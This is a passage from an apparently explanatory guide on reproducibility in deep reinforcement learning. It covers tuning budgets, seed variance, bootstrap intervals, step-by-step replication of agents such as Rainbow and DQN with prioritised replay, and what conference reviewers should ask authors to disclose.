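With one, three or five tuning seeds, DEHB looks better than random search on those seeds but does far worse on new ones. A paper that reported tuning-seed scores for its own method and new-seed scores for the baseline could get the ranking backwards. Eimer and colleagues also found that using more than three tuning seeds often made the final choice of hyperparameters worse, and suggest that the extra seeds make the search harder.

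DEHB did better on harder tasks. On three games from Procgen, a benchmark of randomly generated levels, it was compared with settings that an agent's developers had tuned by hand using 810 training runs. With only 64 runs, DEHB had an average rank of 1.0, against 1.3 for the hand-tuned settings. With 16 runs, it had a rank of 1.7, against 2. Tuning a baseline properly may therefore take much less computing than researchers expect.

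Eimer and colleagues recommend giving the baseline and the new method the same tuning budget and using separate seeds for the final test. Equal budgets are a good minimum, but they don't make the comparison completely fair. An older method may start from values that researchers have refined for years, and a method with more settings has more combinations to explore in the same number of runs.

### Measuring how much an agent relies on tuning

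The number of settings has grown with each generation of agents. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, count 16 for DQN, 20 for DQN with prioritised replay and 25 for Rainbow, excluding those that define the network. They propose a measure of how much an agent's performance depends on tuning it separately for each task.

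Let S(e, h) be the agent's average score on task e with settings h. To make tasks comparable, they rescale the scores on each one so that the 5th percentile of all results becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. For a set E of tasks, the sensitivity is

Φ = (1/|E|) · Σ_e max_h S(e, h) − max_h (1/|E|) · Σ_e S(e, h)

The left-hand term is the average result with the best settings for each task separately. The right-hand term is the best average result from a single combination of settings used on all tasks. Here is an invented example with two games.

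| Settings | Game 1 | Game 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

Tuning each game separately means using A on the first and B on the second, for an average of 0.85. The best shared choice is C, with 0.70, so Φ is 0.15. Suppose a new method raises the separately tuned average to 0.95 but has a Φ of 0.30. Its best shared score is 0.65, so it beats the old method only when it is tuned separately for each game.

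Adkins and colleagues found this pattern in PPO. They tested the plain algorithm and six variants that rescale its inputs or training signals, using 625 combinations of settings on five simulated robot tasks, with 200 runs of each. No variant clearly improved the separately tuned score while lowering sensitivity. The three variants that rescale the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour, raised both the score and the sensitivity. In two of them, sensitivity rose more than the score, so by the formula their best shared settings performed worse than plain PPO's.

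The measure depends on which tasks and values the experimenter includes, and adding easy tasks can make an agent look less sensitive. It also needs many runs because the left-hand term takes a separate maximum for every task. With few runs, chance inflates that term more than the right-hand term, and Φ can come out positive even if the settings make no difference. The experiment included no deep Q-learning agents, so it can't show whether Rainbow's 25 settings make it more sensitive than DQN.

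### How far two groups of the same agent can differ

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), by Henderson and colleagues, made the problem of random seeds widely known. They trained one algorithm ten times with the same settings and averaged the runs in two groups of five. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), the two learning curves seemed to come from different distributions. All the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, as well as their own, had used five seeds or fewer.

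Suppose an agent's scores on a game follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and two laboratories each train the agent five times. The difference between their averages has a standard deviation of 20 × √(2/5), or about 12.6 points. The table gives the chance of a difference in either direction.

| Runs in each group | Differ by more than 10 points | Differ by more than 20 points |
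|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 48% |
| 3 | 54% | 22% |
| 5 | 43% | 11% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 5% | 0.01% |

With five runs each, identical agents differ by more than 10% in 43% of comparisons. In half of those, or about 21% of all comparisons, the difference favours the agent labelled "new". Someone who tests three useless changes, each against a freshly trained baseline, has about an even chance of finding at least one that seems to gain more than 10%.

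A standard deviation of 20% of the mean is realistic for Atari. In Kaiser and colleagues' results for Rainbow after a million steps, the standard deviation over five runs was 9% on Alien, 19% on Q*bert, 21% on Seaquest and 48% on Kangaroo. Some scores are also far from normally distributed. SimPLe's five runs on Pong had a mean of 12.8 and a median of 20.7, so most runs nearly reached the maximum while at least one did very badly.

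### Intervals for a whole benchmark

Averaging over many games cancels some of this noise, but less than researchers often assume. Agarwal and colleagues drew small samples from their 100 runs per game on Atari 100k and recalculated each agent's median score. When they compared SPR with itself, the results could differ by 20% even with 100 runs in each group. The median is also biased in small samples. For SPR, using five runs instead of 100 shifted the expected median by about 3 percentage points, more than a third of SPR's average lead over DrQ(ε).

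Of the two retuned Rainbows, Kielak's has the better published medians, but their analysis of the larger experiment suggests that data-efficient Rainbow may be the better agent.

They recommend the interquartile mean partly because it varies less from sample to sample, so researchers can detect the same improvement with far fewer runs. It also responds to more of the results. If an agent scored zero on nearly half the games, its median might not change, but its interquartile mean would fall sharply. But the interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of scores, so it can miss a gain confined to the hardest games. A paper on a method meant for games with rare rewards therefore needs to report game-by-game results alongside the average.

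To show the uncertainty, Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap. With five runs on each of 26 games, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each game, draw five scores at random from its five runs, putting each score back before the next draw. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the resulting 130 scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of a 95% interval.

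Resampling runs separately within each game keeps each game's share of the total fixed. The confidence interval therefore reflects variation between random seeds, but doesn't indicate how the agent would do on other games. In tests on Atari 100k, these intervals were reliable with ten runs per game and too narrow with three.

Researchers now use these methods outside games too. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports interquartile means with bootstrap intervals and treats two methods as clearly different if their intervals don't overlap. This rule is cautious, but overlapping intervals don't prove that two methods are equally good. Suppose two averages differ by 3 points and each has a standard error of 1. Their 95% intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 to 5.8, which excludes zero. A paper should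 therefore give an interval for the difference.

Agarwal and colleagues applied their methods to full-length Atari training on 55 games and found reason to doubt several accepted rankings. C51's confidence intervals overlapped substantially with those of DQN trained with Adam, although researchers generally consider C51 much better than DQN. Part of C51's lead over the original DQN may therefore come from its use of Adam. On Procgen, they estimated that many methods reported as improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the earlier method on a randomly chosen task.

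A comparison that uses the same fixed seeds for every agent can still be unfair, because those seeds may happen to suit one algorithm. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends running several seeds and saving enough information to rerun each one. It adds that a reproducible result doesn't have to match bit for bit on every graphics processor, as long as the experimenter measures the variation and the conclusion doesn't depend on one seed.

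### What more runs cost

The main objection to requiring equal tuning and enough runs is that it is expensive. In 2017, a full Rainbow run on one Atari game took about ten days on one graphics processor. Five runs on each of 57 games would have taken 2,850 processor-days, and equal tuning of the baseline would have added more. Few university groups could afford that, so a strict minimum number of runs could exclude most of them.

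Training has since become much faster. At under 12 hours per run, as with BTR, those 285 runs would take less than 143 days on one machine, or about two weeks on ten. Simulated robot tasks can take even less time when the whole training loop runs on a graphics processor. Adkins and colleagues completed 4.3 million runs in about 4.5 processor-years, an average of 33 seconds each.

Agarwal and colleagues doubt that cheaper computing alone will solve the problem, because researchers tend to move on to more demanding benchmarks. They recommend getting more information from the runs a group can afford. Calculating a bootstrap interval takes almost no extra computing, and publishing every run's score lets others combine the results later.

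A group with a small budget can also test fewer games more thoroughly, such as by using the 285 runs to test 19 games 15 times each. In the example with a standard deviation of 20, this would reduce the chance of a spurious difference of more than 10 points on a given game from 43% to 17%. The results would provide less evidence about the other 38 games, so the group would have to limit its claim to the kinds of game it tested.

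## Replicating a published agent step by step

Working in a fixed order makes it easier to tell a programming error from a wrong guess about a hidden setting. The replicator first determines which settings can be found in the published sources, then checks the program on cases with known answers, and only then guesses the remaining settings.

### Collect every version and list every setting

The paper may have several versions, and corrections sometimes appear only in the later ones. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that the C51 paper first reported wrong scores because of a mistake about the time limit on games, and that a later version corrected this in an erratum. They think a PPO score of 2,311,815 on Atlantis is almost certainly wrong too, because an agent could hardly reach it in 30 minutes of play.

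Code also changes, so "We used the Baselines DQN" is an incomplete description without the exact version. According to Dopamine's early notes, Google fixed a "subtle bug" in IQN, a successor to C51, on 16 October 2018, so IQN scores from before and after that date may come from different programs. In September 2018 a GitHub user, DanielTakeshi (2018), ran the Pong command from the instructions for OpenAI's Baselines library and scored −20.7, where the worst possible score is −21. DanielTakeshi later got Breakout to work with several seeds, but only after changing the library's default settings. One suggestion was to use an exploration schedule closer to the one OpenAI had used before it changed its DQN code in about October 2017.

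If the paper and code leave a gap, the original researchers may be able to fill it. muupan (2016) published Mnih's e-mailed answers about an agent that learns action probabilities as well as values. They include an RMSProp constant of 0.1 and a factor of 0.5 on the value gradients. Mnih also clarified the units, saying that the one-day results took 320 million frames, or 80 million agent steps.

The replicator can then list the value each source gives for each setting. The table does this for some of Rainbow's settings, using the paper, Dopamine's file of Rainbow's published settings, and the code for a Rainbow variant on GitVerse.

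| Setting | Rainbow paper | Dopamine's file | Variant's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε_A | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | Set elsewhere |
| Priority exponent α | 0.5 | Not listed | 0.5, written as a square root |
| Correction exponent β | 0.4 rising to 1 | Not listed | Fixed at 0.5 |
| Priority floor ε_p | Not given | Not listed | 10⁻¹⁰, added to the loss |
| Normalisation scope | Not given | Not listed | Minibatch |

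The last column fills both gaps with values from a different program, which contradicts the paper on β. That program also multiplies each transition's loss by its importance weight before using the loss to set the new priority, which no settings file would show. Because the weights depend on the largest one in the minibatch, a transition's stored priority depends partly on which other transitions the program drew with it. The list should therefore mark each value as published, taken from the original code, taken from someone else's code, or guessed.

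### What Dopamine's configuration files disclose

Dopamine's files are a good model for such a list. Castro and colleagues put each experiment's settings in a single file and printed the files for all four of their agents in an appendix. Each agent has one file of default settings, similar across all four, and at least one file of settings from the literature. Google explains that the defaults give the agents the same exploration and target-network schedules because changing these "can significantly affect performance" even when the algorithms are the same.

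On Seaquest, the choice of file changed the ranking of the agents. With the published settings, C51 was far ahead of the others and Rainbow beat IQN. With the defaults, IQN led from early in training.

A line missing from IQN's file may have contributed to this. Castro and colleagues' table of published settings lists the loss of a life as the end of a training episode for IQN. The files for C51 and Rainbow contain the line that turns this rule on, but IQN's file does not. If the chart of published settings came from these files, IQN trained without a signal that C51 and Rainbow had, on a game where Roderick and colleagues found that the signal helped DQN significantly. Another possible cause is that IQN's defaults count three real rewards in each target instead of one.

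The same table gives DQN's published evaluation rate as 0.01, but the DQN file has the correct value, 0.05. A replicator should compare a paper's tables with its files even when both come from the same researchers.

A value that looks like an error may be a correct conversion. The RMSProp constant is 0.01 in the DQN paper but 0.00001 in Dopamine's file for the same agent. The smaller value is close to 0.01/1,024, the equivalent constant for an averaged loss, but the file has no comment explaining the change. If the library adds the constant before taking the square root, a replicator who "corrected" it to 0.01 would make updates about 30 times too small for parameters with small gradients.

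### Put every number in the same units

DeepMind's DQN Zoo expresses all its settings in frames to avoid a "confusing mix" of frames and learning steps. Dopamine's files use agent steps, while the tables in its paper use frames. Either unit works if the replicator converts every setting to it and records the original values too. Multiplying out the training length is a quick way to check the conversion. Dopamine's files specify 200 iterations of 250,000 agent steps, which at four frames per step makes the standard 200 million frames.

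Some units remain ambiguous. OpenAI found that the exploration schedule had a "huge impact" on its DQN, and its final version lowered ε_x to 0.1 over the first million steps and to 0.01 over the next 24 million. That decline lasts for half of a standard run if these are agent steps, but only an eighth if they are frames.

To check whether the program sums or averages the loss, the replicator computes the gradient for one transition and then for a minibatch of 32 copies of it, with every importance weight set to 1. The two gradients are equal if the program averages, and the second is 32 times as large if it sums. For a single transition with an error of 0.5, the gradient with respect to the network's estimate has a magnitude of 0.5 if the loss multiplies the squared error by ½ and 1 if it doesn't.

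### Reproduce the baseline before the new method

A replicator should first run the baseline under its original protocol and compare the results with the published scores. Toromanoff and colleagues started from an open-source version of Rainbow and tested it on some games under the original conditions before applying the stricter protocol, under which Rainbow's median fell from 4.20% to 2.66% of the human record. Without the initial check, a faulty program could have explained the fall just as well.

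They also listed the differences that remained. Their program calculates a priority for each new transition, whereas the original gives it the highest priority so far. In some experiments they resized the screen images with a different library, because the usual one wasn't available on their supercomputer. They expected the change in priorities to have little effect but didn't test it separately.

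OpenAI advises comparing any agent with random play, because random play can look like early learning. It also advises looking at the images the network receives. OpenAI's own DQN did badly on Seaquest because a mistake in the greyscale conversion had made the fish disappear. Someone who tuned the learning rate before checking the images could have spent weeks without finding the mistake.

A replicator can't expect to match the published scores exactly on every game. DeepMind aims to match the mean and median scores over 57 games, and warns that scores on a single game can differ because of the emulator, the image-resizing algorithm or the version of the game file. It has published learning curves from five runs of each agent on every game, so a replicator can compare a whole curve instead of one final score.

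If a complex baseline agent fails, testing simpler related agents can help locate the fault. In *Reproduce Rainbow Results*, a post on the Ray forum, a user reports that RLlib's tuned Rainbow example scored −20.75 on Pong after a million steps. Kaiser and colleagues' Rainbow averaged 20.6 after the same number. The user had reproduced Double DQN and distributional DQN, so the fault was probably in one of Rainbow's other parts or in the settings for the combination. Adding those parts to the working Double DQN one at a time would show after which addition the agent fails to learn.

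### Test the replay buffer on four transitions

A prioritised replay buffer can have bugs that never cause an error message, but a test with four transitions exposes many of them in seconds. Suppose α is 0.5 and the program adds 0.01 to each error before applying the exponent, the form in coax's documentation. Recorded errors of 0, 0.03, 0.24 and 0.99 then give sampling weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and about 1. The table compares the correct shares of draws with those produced by three common mistakes.

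| Recorded error | Correct share | Floor added after the exponent | No floor | α applied twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 0.6% | 0% | 12.8% |
| 0.03 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 10.4% | 18.1% |
| 0.24 | 27.8% | 29.4% | 29.5% | 28.6% |
| 0.99 | 55.6% | 59.2% | 60.0% | 40.5% |

An implementer can easily apply the exponent twice by mistake, once in the agent and once in the buffer. Over 100,000 draws, chance should move each share by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, so a gap of half a point probably has another cause.

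The replicator can use the same buffer to test the importance weights. With β = 1 and normalisation over the whole buffer, the four weights should be 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. To check whether the program normalises over the buffer or the minibatch, the replicator looks at a minibatch containing only the last two transitions. Their weights are 0.2 and 0.1 if the program divides by the largest weight in the buffer, and 1 and 0.5 if it divides by the largest in the minibatch.

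Finally, the replicator should change the zero error to 0.99 and draw again. That transition's share of the draws should rise from 5.6% to 37%. If it doesn't, the program isn't updating priorities. A transition that overwrites an old one should start with the priority the paper specifies, not the old transition's priority.

### Fix the randomness while debugging

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a DQN program that gives the same result every time on the same machine. They gave exploration, minibatch sampling and the idle actions at the start of each game their own seeded random-number generators, fixed the network's initial parameters, and turned on deterministic arithmetic on the graphics processor. They confirmed that this worked by checking that separate runs had identical network parameters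 at intervals throughout training.

They then let one source of randomness vary at a time and trained five agents on Breakout for each.

| Source allowed to vary | Mean final score | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0% |
| Minibatch sampling | 132.8 | 7% |
| Graphics processor's arithmetic | 126.5 | 12% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 17% |
| Sticky actions | 29.0 | 38% |
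| Initial network | 108.6 | 44% |

The ranking is rough because a standard deviation estimated from five runs is imprecise. If the scores are roughly normal, the true standard deviation for the graphics processor could be from about 7% to 36%. The agents with sticky actions also had a lower final exploration rate and were evaluated differently, so their mean isn't comparable with the others.

The five agents trained on the graphics processor diverged even though they had the same seeds, settings and code. Tiny rounding differences eventually change an action, after which the agents collect different experience and drift further apart. When Nagarajan and colleagues ran their deterministic program on two machines with different graphics processors and software, each machine repeated its own learning curve exactly, but the two curves differed. A replicator therefore shouldn't expect to match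 a published curve just by copying its seed.

Determinism is most useful for catching accidental changes. After tidying the code, a replicator can rerun the first few thousand updates and compare the parameters with those from the original code. Any difference means the edit changed what the program does. But a deterministic run is only one sample of how the agent performs. The deterministic agent's 146.7 is higher than the average of every group with some randomness, so reporting it alone would overstate what DQN usually achieves.

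Nagarajan and colleagues' paper is also unclear about which network its main experiments used. The main text describes the standard 2015 network for all agents, but the supplement attributes the jumpiness of one learning curve to a smaller network from 2013. The released code should show which one was used.

### Vary the unknown settings in a fixed order

Once the baseline and buffer pass these tests, the replicator can train the new agent and try different values for the settings that are still unknown. A sensible order begins with the cheapest tests and leaves until last the settings most likely to hide a mistake:

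1. Evaluation settings, such as ε_x and the time limit, which need only the saved networks.
2. Choices with two or three options, such as a summed or averaged loss, the normalisation scope, and whether losing a life ends an episode.
3. The priority floor and ε_A, in large steps.
4. The lengths of the exploration and β schedules.
5. The learning rate, because changing it can compensate for a wrong choice in any of the previous steps.

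The normalisation scope comes before the floor because it determines how many floors are worth testing. In public code, the floor is 10⁻¹⁰ in the Rainbow variant on GitVerse, 10⁻⁶ in labml's *DQN Experiment with Atari Breakout*, 10⁻⁵ in DI-engine and 0.01 in PFRL. In the earlier worked example, with the floor added before the exponent, a zero-error transition has a 0.004% chance of another replay at the lowest of these floors and a 92% chance at the highest. Testing 10⁻⁶ and 0.01 covers most of that range with minibatch normalisation, but with buffer-wide normalisation each floor also produces a different step size, so two values may not be enough.

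Even a published value may need to change when another part of the agent changes. Toromanoff and colleagues found that Rainbow's α of 0.5 made training unstable in Rainbow-IQN. The losses in Rainbow-IQN were more spread out, so the program replayed some transitions too often. They tried four lower values on five games and chose 0.2.

The replicator should decide in advance how many hyperparameter combinations to try, report all of them, and use new seeds to rerun any that match the paper's results.

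### What to log and what each symptom suggests

Final scores give little help in finding a fault. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes rebuilding an agent that learns from human preferences. The project took about eight months instead of the expected three, and most of the extra work was debugging. One fault, in the normalisation of rewards and images, took a couple of months to find because the affected network's accuracy looked fine. Training worked much better when the network received the difference between successive frames, which removed the background, and this gave the clue to the fault.

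Rahtz also missed a threading bug for several months by ignoring a slow fall in the number of frames processed per second. The advice that followed was to log every available measurement and to write down the question that each run should answer. For deep Q-learning with prioritised replay, these measurements are the most useful:

| Measurement | Warning sign | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transitions at the floor | Most of the buffer | A floor too high for the typical error, or an agent that finds no reward |
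| Share never replayed before being overwritten | More than a fraction of a per cent | The priority given to new transitions |
| Mean and minimum normalised weight | A steep fall as β rises | Buffer-wide normalisation with a low floor |
| √v̂ for each layer, beside ε_A | Most values below ε_A | The scale of the loss and of the weights |
| Current ε_x, by agent step | A fall four times too fast or too slow | Frames mistaken for agent steps |
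| Frames processed per second | A slow decline | Memory leaks and threading |
| Lowest unclipped reward | About −1 million | A score counter that has returned to zero |

The expected share of transitions never replayed depends on when the program counts them. With uniform replay and an average of eight replays per transition, only about 0.03% of transitions leave the buffer without being replayed. Prioritised replay should lower this figure, because new transitions enter at the highest priority. A snapshot of the whole buffer gives a higher figure because it includes recent transitions still waiting for their first replay, which make up about 2.5% of the buffer in the earlier worked example.

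The last row comes from Toromanoff and colleagues, who found that the emulator returns a reward of −1 million when the score on Asterix reaches a million. Their agent was playing almost perfectly, but its reported scores jumped between zero and a million. A log that records only clipped rewards would hide the cause.

### A constructed diagnosis

The following case is invented, but its numbers follow from the formulas for importance weights and Adam. An agent with prioritised replay improves for 30 million agent steps and then plateaus well below the published score. It has an α of 0.6, a floor of 10⁻⁶ added before the exponent, and Rainbow's ε_A of 0.00015. The paper didn't specify the scope for normalising the weights, and the replicator chose the whole buffer. Without importance weights, a typical gradient would be 10⁻³.

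| Logged value | 5 million steps | 25 million steps | 50 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.46 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Mean normalised weight | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.0013 |
| Typical √v̂ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Typical step | 0.21 η | 0.05 η | 0.009 η |
| Share of transitions at the floor | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| ε_x | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Exploration and the share of transitions at the floor haven't changed, so neither obviously explains why learning stopped when it did. But the mean weight has fallen 30-fold, and the typical step is less than a twentieth of its earlier size. The replicator suspects that the rising β has made the updates too small.

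To test this, the replicator restarts training from the state saved at 25 million steps. One copy continues unchanged and stalls again. Another normalises over the minibatch, which raises the mean weight to 0.4 and the typical step to 0.73 η, and its score starts to climb. A third keeps buffer-wide normalisation but lowers ε_A to 10⁻⁸, so Adam cancels the effect of the small weights on step size. It also recovers, which suggests that the problem was the size of the steps rather than the balance between transitions. The replicator repeats all three runs with other seeds before accepting the result.

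The replicator can't tell from these runs which scope the original researchers used, because raising the floor to 0.01 would also have kept the mean weight at about 0.3 at the end of training. The runs do show that a floor of 10⁻⁶, buffer-wide normalisation and Rainbow's ε_A don't work together in this agent. The replicator should record the minibatch scope as inferred.

Restarting this way requires a saved copy of the network, the optimiser's averages and the replay buffer. Dopamine saves its state after every iteration but keeps only the last few copies, so a replicator has to copy some elsewhere during the run. A compressed buffer takes up to about 1.2 gigabytes.

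### When a failed replication counts against the claim

If the baseline doesn't reach its published score, a low score for the new method is only weak evidence against it, because the same fault may affect both. A failed replication is the strongest evidence against the published result when the replicator runs the original code with its original settings, matches the baseline, trains enough agents with new seeds and still finds no gain. The published gain was then probably due to luck or to choosing the best runs, although a changed library or emulator could also explain the difference.

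Without the original code, failing to reproduce the gain at one guessed value shows only that the setting is unknown. The case against the claim becomes stronger as the replicator tries more plausible values without seeing the gain. Two floors, two normalisation scopes and two loss scales make eight combinations. With five runs of each on two games, at 12 hours per run, testing them would take 40 days on one machine. If the gain never appears, the failure counts against the method as the paper describes it, even if some undisclosed value would have made it work. The original researchers can respond by publishing that value. If the gain appears with only some combinations, the method may work, but the claim should be limited to those settings.

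The precision of the replication matters too. Suppose a paper reports a gain of 20 points, and the replicator gets a gain of 5 points with a 95% interval from −12 to 22. That interval includes both zero and the published gain, so the result doesn't contradict the paper, and the replicator needs more runs.

A lower score under a different protocol isn't a failed replication. Toromanoff and colleagues changed the rules for training and scoring, so their lower median doesn't show that Rainbow's published score was wrong.

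## What a reviewer should ask for

A replicator can spend weeks guessing a hidden setting that the original researchers can usually look up in minutes. Peer review is a good time to ask them, because they still have the program and want the paper accepted. But reviewers can't ask about everything. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, told its 2026 reviewers to ask the authors ideally three to five key questions and to explain how possible answers would change their evaluation. A reviewer therefore needs to know which settings to ask about first.

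### Eight requests in order

| Request | Reason | Example of an acceptable answer | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full configuration of every agent, including baselines | Shows which settings differ and could explain the gain | One file per agent, with library versions and the origin of any borrowed scores | Insist |
| 2. Formula and value of the priority floor | Determines whether a zero-error transition is ever replayed | 0.01, added to the absolute TD error before the exponent of 0.6 | Insist |
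| 3. Normalisation scope and β schedule | Can change the size of updates more than 100-fold | Largest weight in the minibatch; β rises linearly from 0.4 to 1 over 50 million agent steps | Insist |
| 4. All optimiser constants | ε_A determines how far small gradients move a parameter | Adam with η = 0.0000625, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε_A = 0.00015; loss averaged over the minibatch | Insist |
| 5. Exploration in training and evaluation | Changes the data in the buffer and the score of a trained network | ε_x falls linearly from 1 to 0.01 over 250,000 agent steps; 0.001 in evaluation, for every agent | Insist |
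| 6. Tuning ranges and budget for each method | Better tuning can produce a gain by itself | The same ten-run budget for each method on three games, then new seeds for the final scores | Insist |
| 7. Crossed ablation, if the settings differ from the baseline's | Separates the method's gain from the settings' | The old method with the new settings, on at least a few games | Insist on this or a narrower claim |
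| 8. Code that matches the paper | Lets others check the other answers | The version that produced the scores, with commands for the baselines too | Request |

The first six requests need no new training, so a reviewer can insist on them and combine them in one question. The request for the configurations comes first because comparing them shows which other answers matter most. For example, if neither agent uses prioritised replay, the reviewer can skip the requests about the priority floor and the importance weights.

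For any setting, a reviewer can accept the answer "We used the library's default, in this version, and never changed it." "We used standard settings" is too vague, because the floors in PFRL and Dopamine differ by a factor of 100 million and either could pass as standard.

Researchers are most likely to leave out how they tuned the baseline. Obando-Ceron and colleagues observe that researchers typically inherit hyperparameters from earlier methods or tune them specifically for the proposed one, so the baseline can be left with old values while the new method gets newly tuned ones. The project's total computing gives a clue to how much tuning went unreported. NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, asks authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, such as for preliminary or failed runs. If a paper reports 300 runs and the project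 took 1,000, the reviewer can ask how the other 700 were divided among the methods.

A reviewer should explain what depends on the answer to a question. For example, a reviewer might ask whether the baseline used the same ε_A as the new agent, and add that the comparison stands if it did. If it didn't, the authors should either rerun the baseline with the new agent's value or stop crediting the whole gain to the method.

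### When a laboratory can't afford the ablation

Only the crossed ablation requires much more computing. Clark and colleagues' BTR agent needs 12 hours per run, so five runs on each of five games would take one desktop computer twelve and a half days. ICML scheduled two weeks for discussion between authors and reviewers in 2026, so a group with one machine could barely finish in time. NeurIPS lets authors include new results in their responses, but still bases its decision on the original submission.

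If a small laboratory can't afford these runs, the reviewer can let it either test the missing combination on fewer games or smaller tasks, or narrow the claim from "our replay method improves the score" to "our agent, with these settings, scores higher than the published baseline". The narrower claim requires no new runs and may be all that the evidence supports.

But small laboratories are worse off when nobody runs these tests. Obando-Ceron and colleagues point out that published methods are hard to use for groups without large computing budgets because the methods need retuning. If the original researchers ran a crossed ablation, many of these groups might not have to run their own.

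### Why released code is not enough

If the researchers release their code, a reviewer has little need to ask separately for the floor, the normalisation scope and the optimiser constants, because the code contains these values and is more reliable than a written description. But the code doesn't show whether the gain survives a different value. It also rarely includes the values the researchers tried and rejected, or the program behind baseline scores copied from an earlier paper.

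Released code can also preserve a mistake, because every rerun repeats it. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, list this among the most frequent objections to code policies, and agree that rebuilding an algorithm from its description alone has significant value. A rebuilt program can expose the mistake, but only if the paper describes the method fully enough.

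Reviewers often don't read a paper's code. In a survey after the NeurIPS 2019 reviews, reviewers said in 5,298 responses that a paper came with code. They had looked at it in 2,255 of those cases (43%) and found it useful in 1,315. In 3,881 responses, they wanted code that wasn't provided. A reviewer with half an hour can check three places: the function that stores priorities, the one that calculates importance weights, and the line that creates the optimiser. If any of them contradicts the paper, the reviewer should ask which version produced the scores.

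### What checklists have achieved

Pineau and colleagues helped run the reproducibility programme NeurIPS introduced in 2019. It had three parts: a policy that expected but did not require code for accepted papers with new algorithms, a compulsory checklist, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019.

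The programme probably contributed to that rise, but it had no comparison group, and releasing code was already becoming more common. At ICML 2019, which encouraged code and considered its availability in acceptance decisions, the share reached 67%. The effect of the checklist itself is less clear. Only 34% of reviewers found the answers useful, and Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved the papers.

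Some of the answers support the criticism that long lists turn into box-ticking. About 40% of authors said they had provided code with the initial submission, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers. In 89% of submissions, the authors said they had described how they ran their experiments, yet in 36% they marked error bars as not applicable. At least a quarter of submissions must therefore have done both.

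This is a good reason to ask for values instead of a yes or no. An author can tick "hyperparameters reported" without thinking about the priority floor, but has to look it up to write "0.01". A reader can then compare that number with the code. Specific checklists can also improve reporting. Pineau and colleagues cite evidence from medicine that CONSORT, a checklist for clinical trials, made reports more complete on 22 items.

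### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they lack a checklist. One question in the 2026 version is whether the paper specifies the details needed to understand the results, such as hyperparameters, how the researchers chose them, and the "type of optimizer". An author could give the optimizer as "Adam" and leave out ε_A. But another question covers all the information needed to reproduce the main results, to the extent that it affects the claims, and a reviewer can cite it when requesting ε_A, the floor or the normalisation scope.

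The reviewer can't automatically reject a paper for a missing answer, though. NeurIPS generally accepts "no" with a justification, and it doesn't allow rejection just for missing code unless the code is central to the contribution. If a reviewer asks for code during the response period, the authors can send an anonymous link to the area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews. ICML is somewhat stricter. It lists "inadequate reproducibility" among its example reasons to reject a paper, and it tells authors in its instructions that decisions will take into account reproducibility and the availability of code.

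Neither conference requires reviewers to read supplementary material, and ICML reviewers can ignore appendices too. So if a setting differs from the baseline's and could explain the gain, it belongs in the main text, even with a limit of eight or nine pages. The other settings can go in an appendix.

NeurIPS mentions reproducing a paper's results under clarity, and ICML mentions it under presentation. A reviewer can raise a missing value there if it only makes replication harder. If the missing value could account for the gain, the reviewer should raise it under quality at NeurIPS or soundness at ICML, because it affects whether the evidence supports the claim.

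Replicators can also submit to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which becomes an official NeurIPS track in 2026. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites confirmations as well as failures. A study must first pass review at the journal TMLR and must concern work published since 2025, so a replication of Rainbow alone would be ineligible.

### Rainbow against the list

Applying the list to two papers shows which questions remain after careful reporting. Rainbow (Hessel et al., 2017) is older and well documented. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* is recent and introduces FreshPER, a method for training language models.

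| Request | Rainbow | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | Rainbow in full tables; no separate settings for the rerun baselines | Two sets of training settings, with the tasks that used each |
| Priority floor | None mentioned | A constant with no value |
| Normalisation scope | None mentioned | A maximum with no scope |
| β schedule | 0.4 to 1 over training | Described as rising to 1, but listed only as 0.4 |
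| Optimiser | Adam, with η and ε_A | Learning rate and its schedule; no optimiser named |
| Exploration | Full for training; unclear whether noise stays on in evaluation | Settings for random word choice; unclear whether evaluation used them |
| Tuning | Values tried for three settings, but not for ε_A | Three values of its main new setting on two tasks |
| Crossed ablation | Components removed, but settings not crossed | One relevant comparison on one task |
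| Code | No link | Public |

The most important details missing from Rainbow are the floor, the normalisation scope and the reason for its ε_A. Hessel and colleagues list the learning rates they compared, but they list no other values of ε_A and describe no experiment behind their choice. A reviewer should ask whether they tuned ε_A and whether they used the same value for the baselines they reran.

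Rainbow reports a median score of 223% for its agent and 164% for its own rerun of C51. A reviewer should ask for the rerun's settings, because without them readers can't tell how much of the 59-point gap in the main comparison came from a different learning rate or a different value of Adam's ε. Scores for four other baselines came from those agents' own papers.

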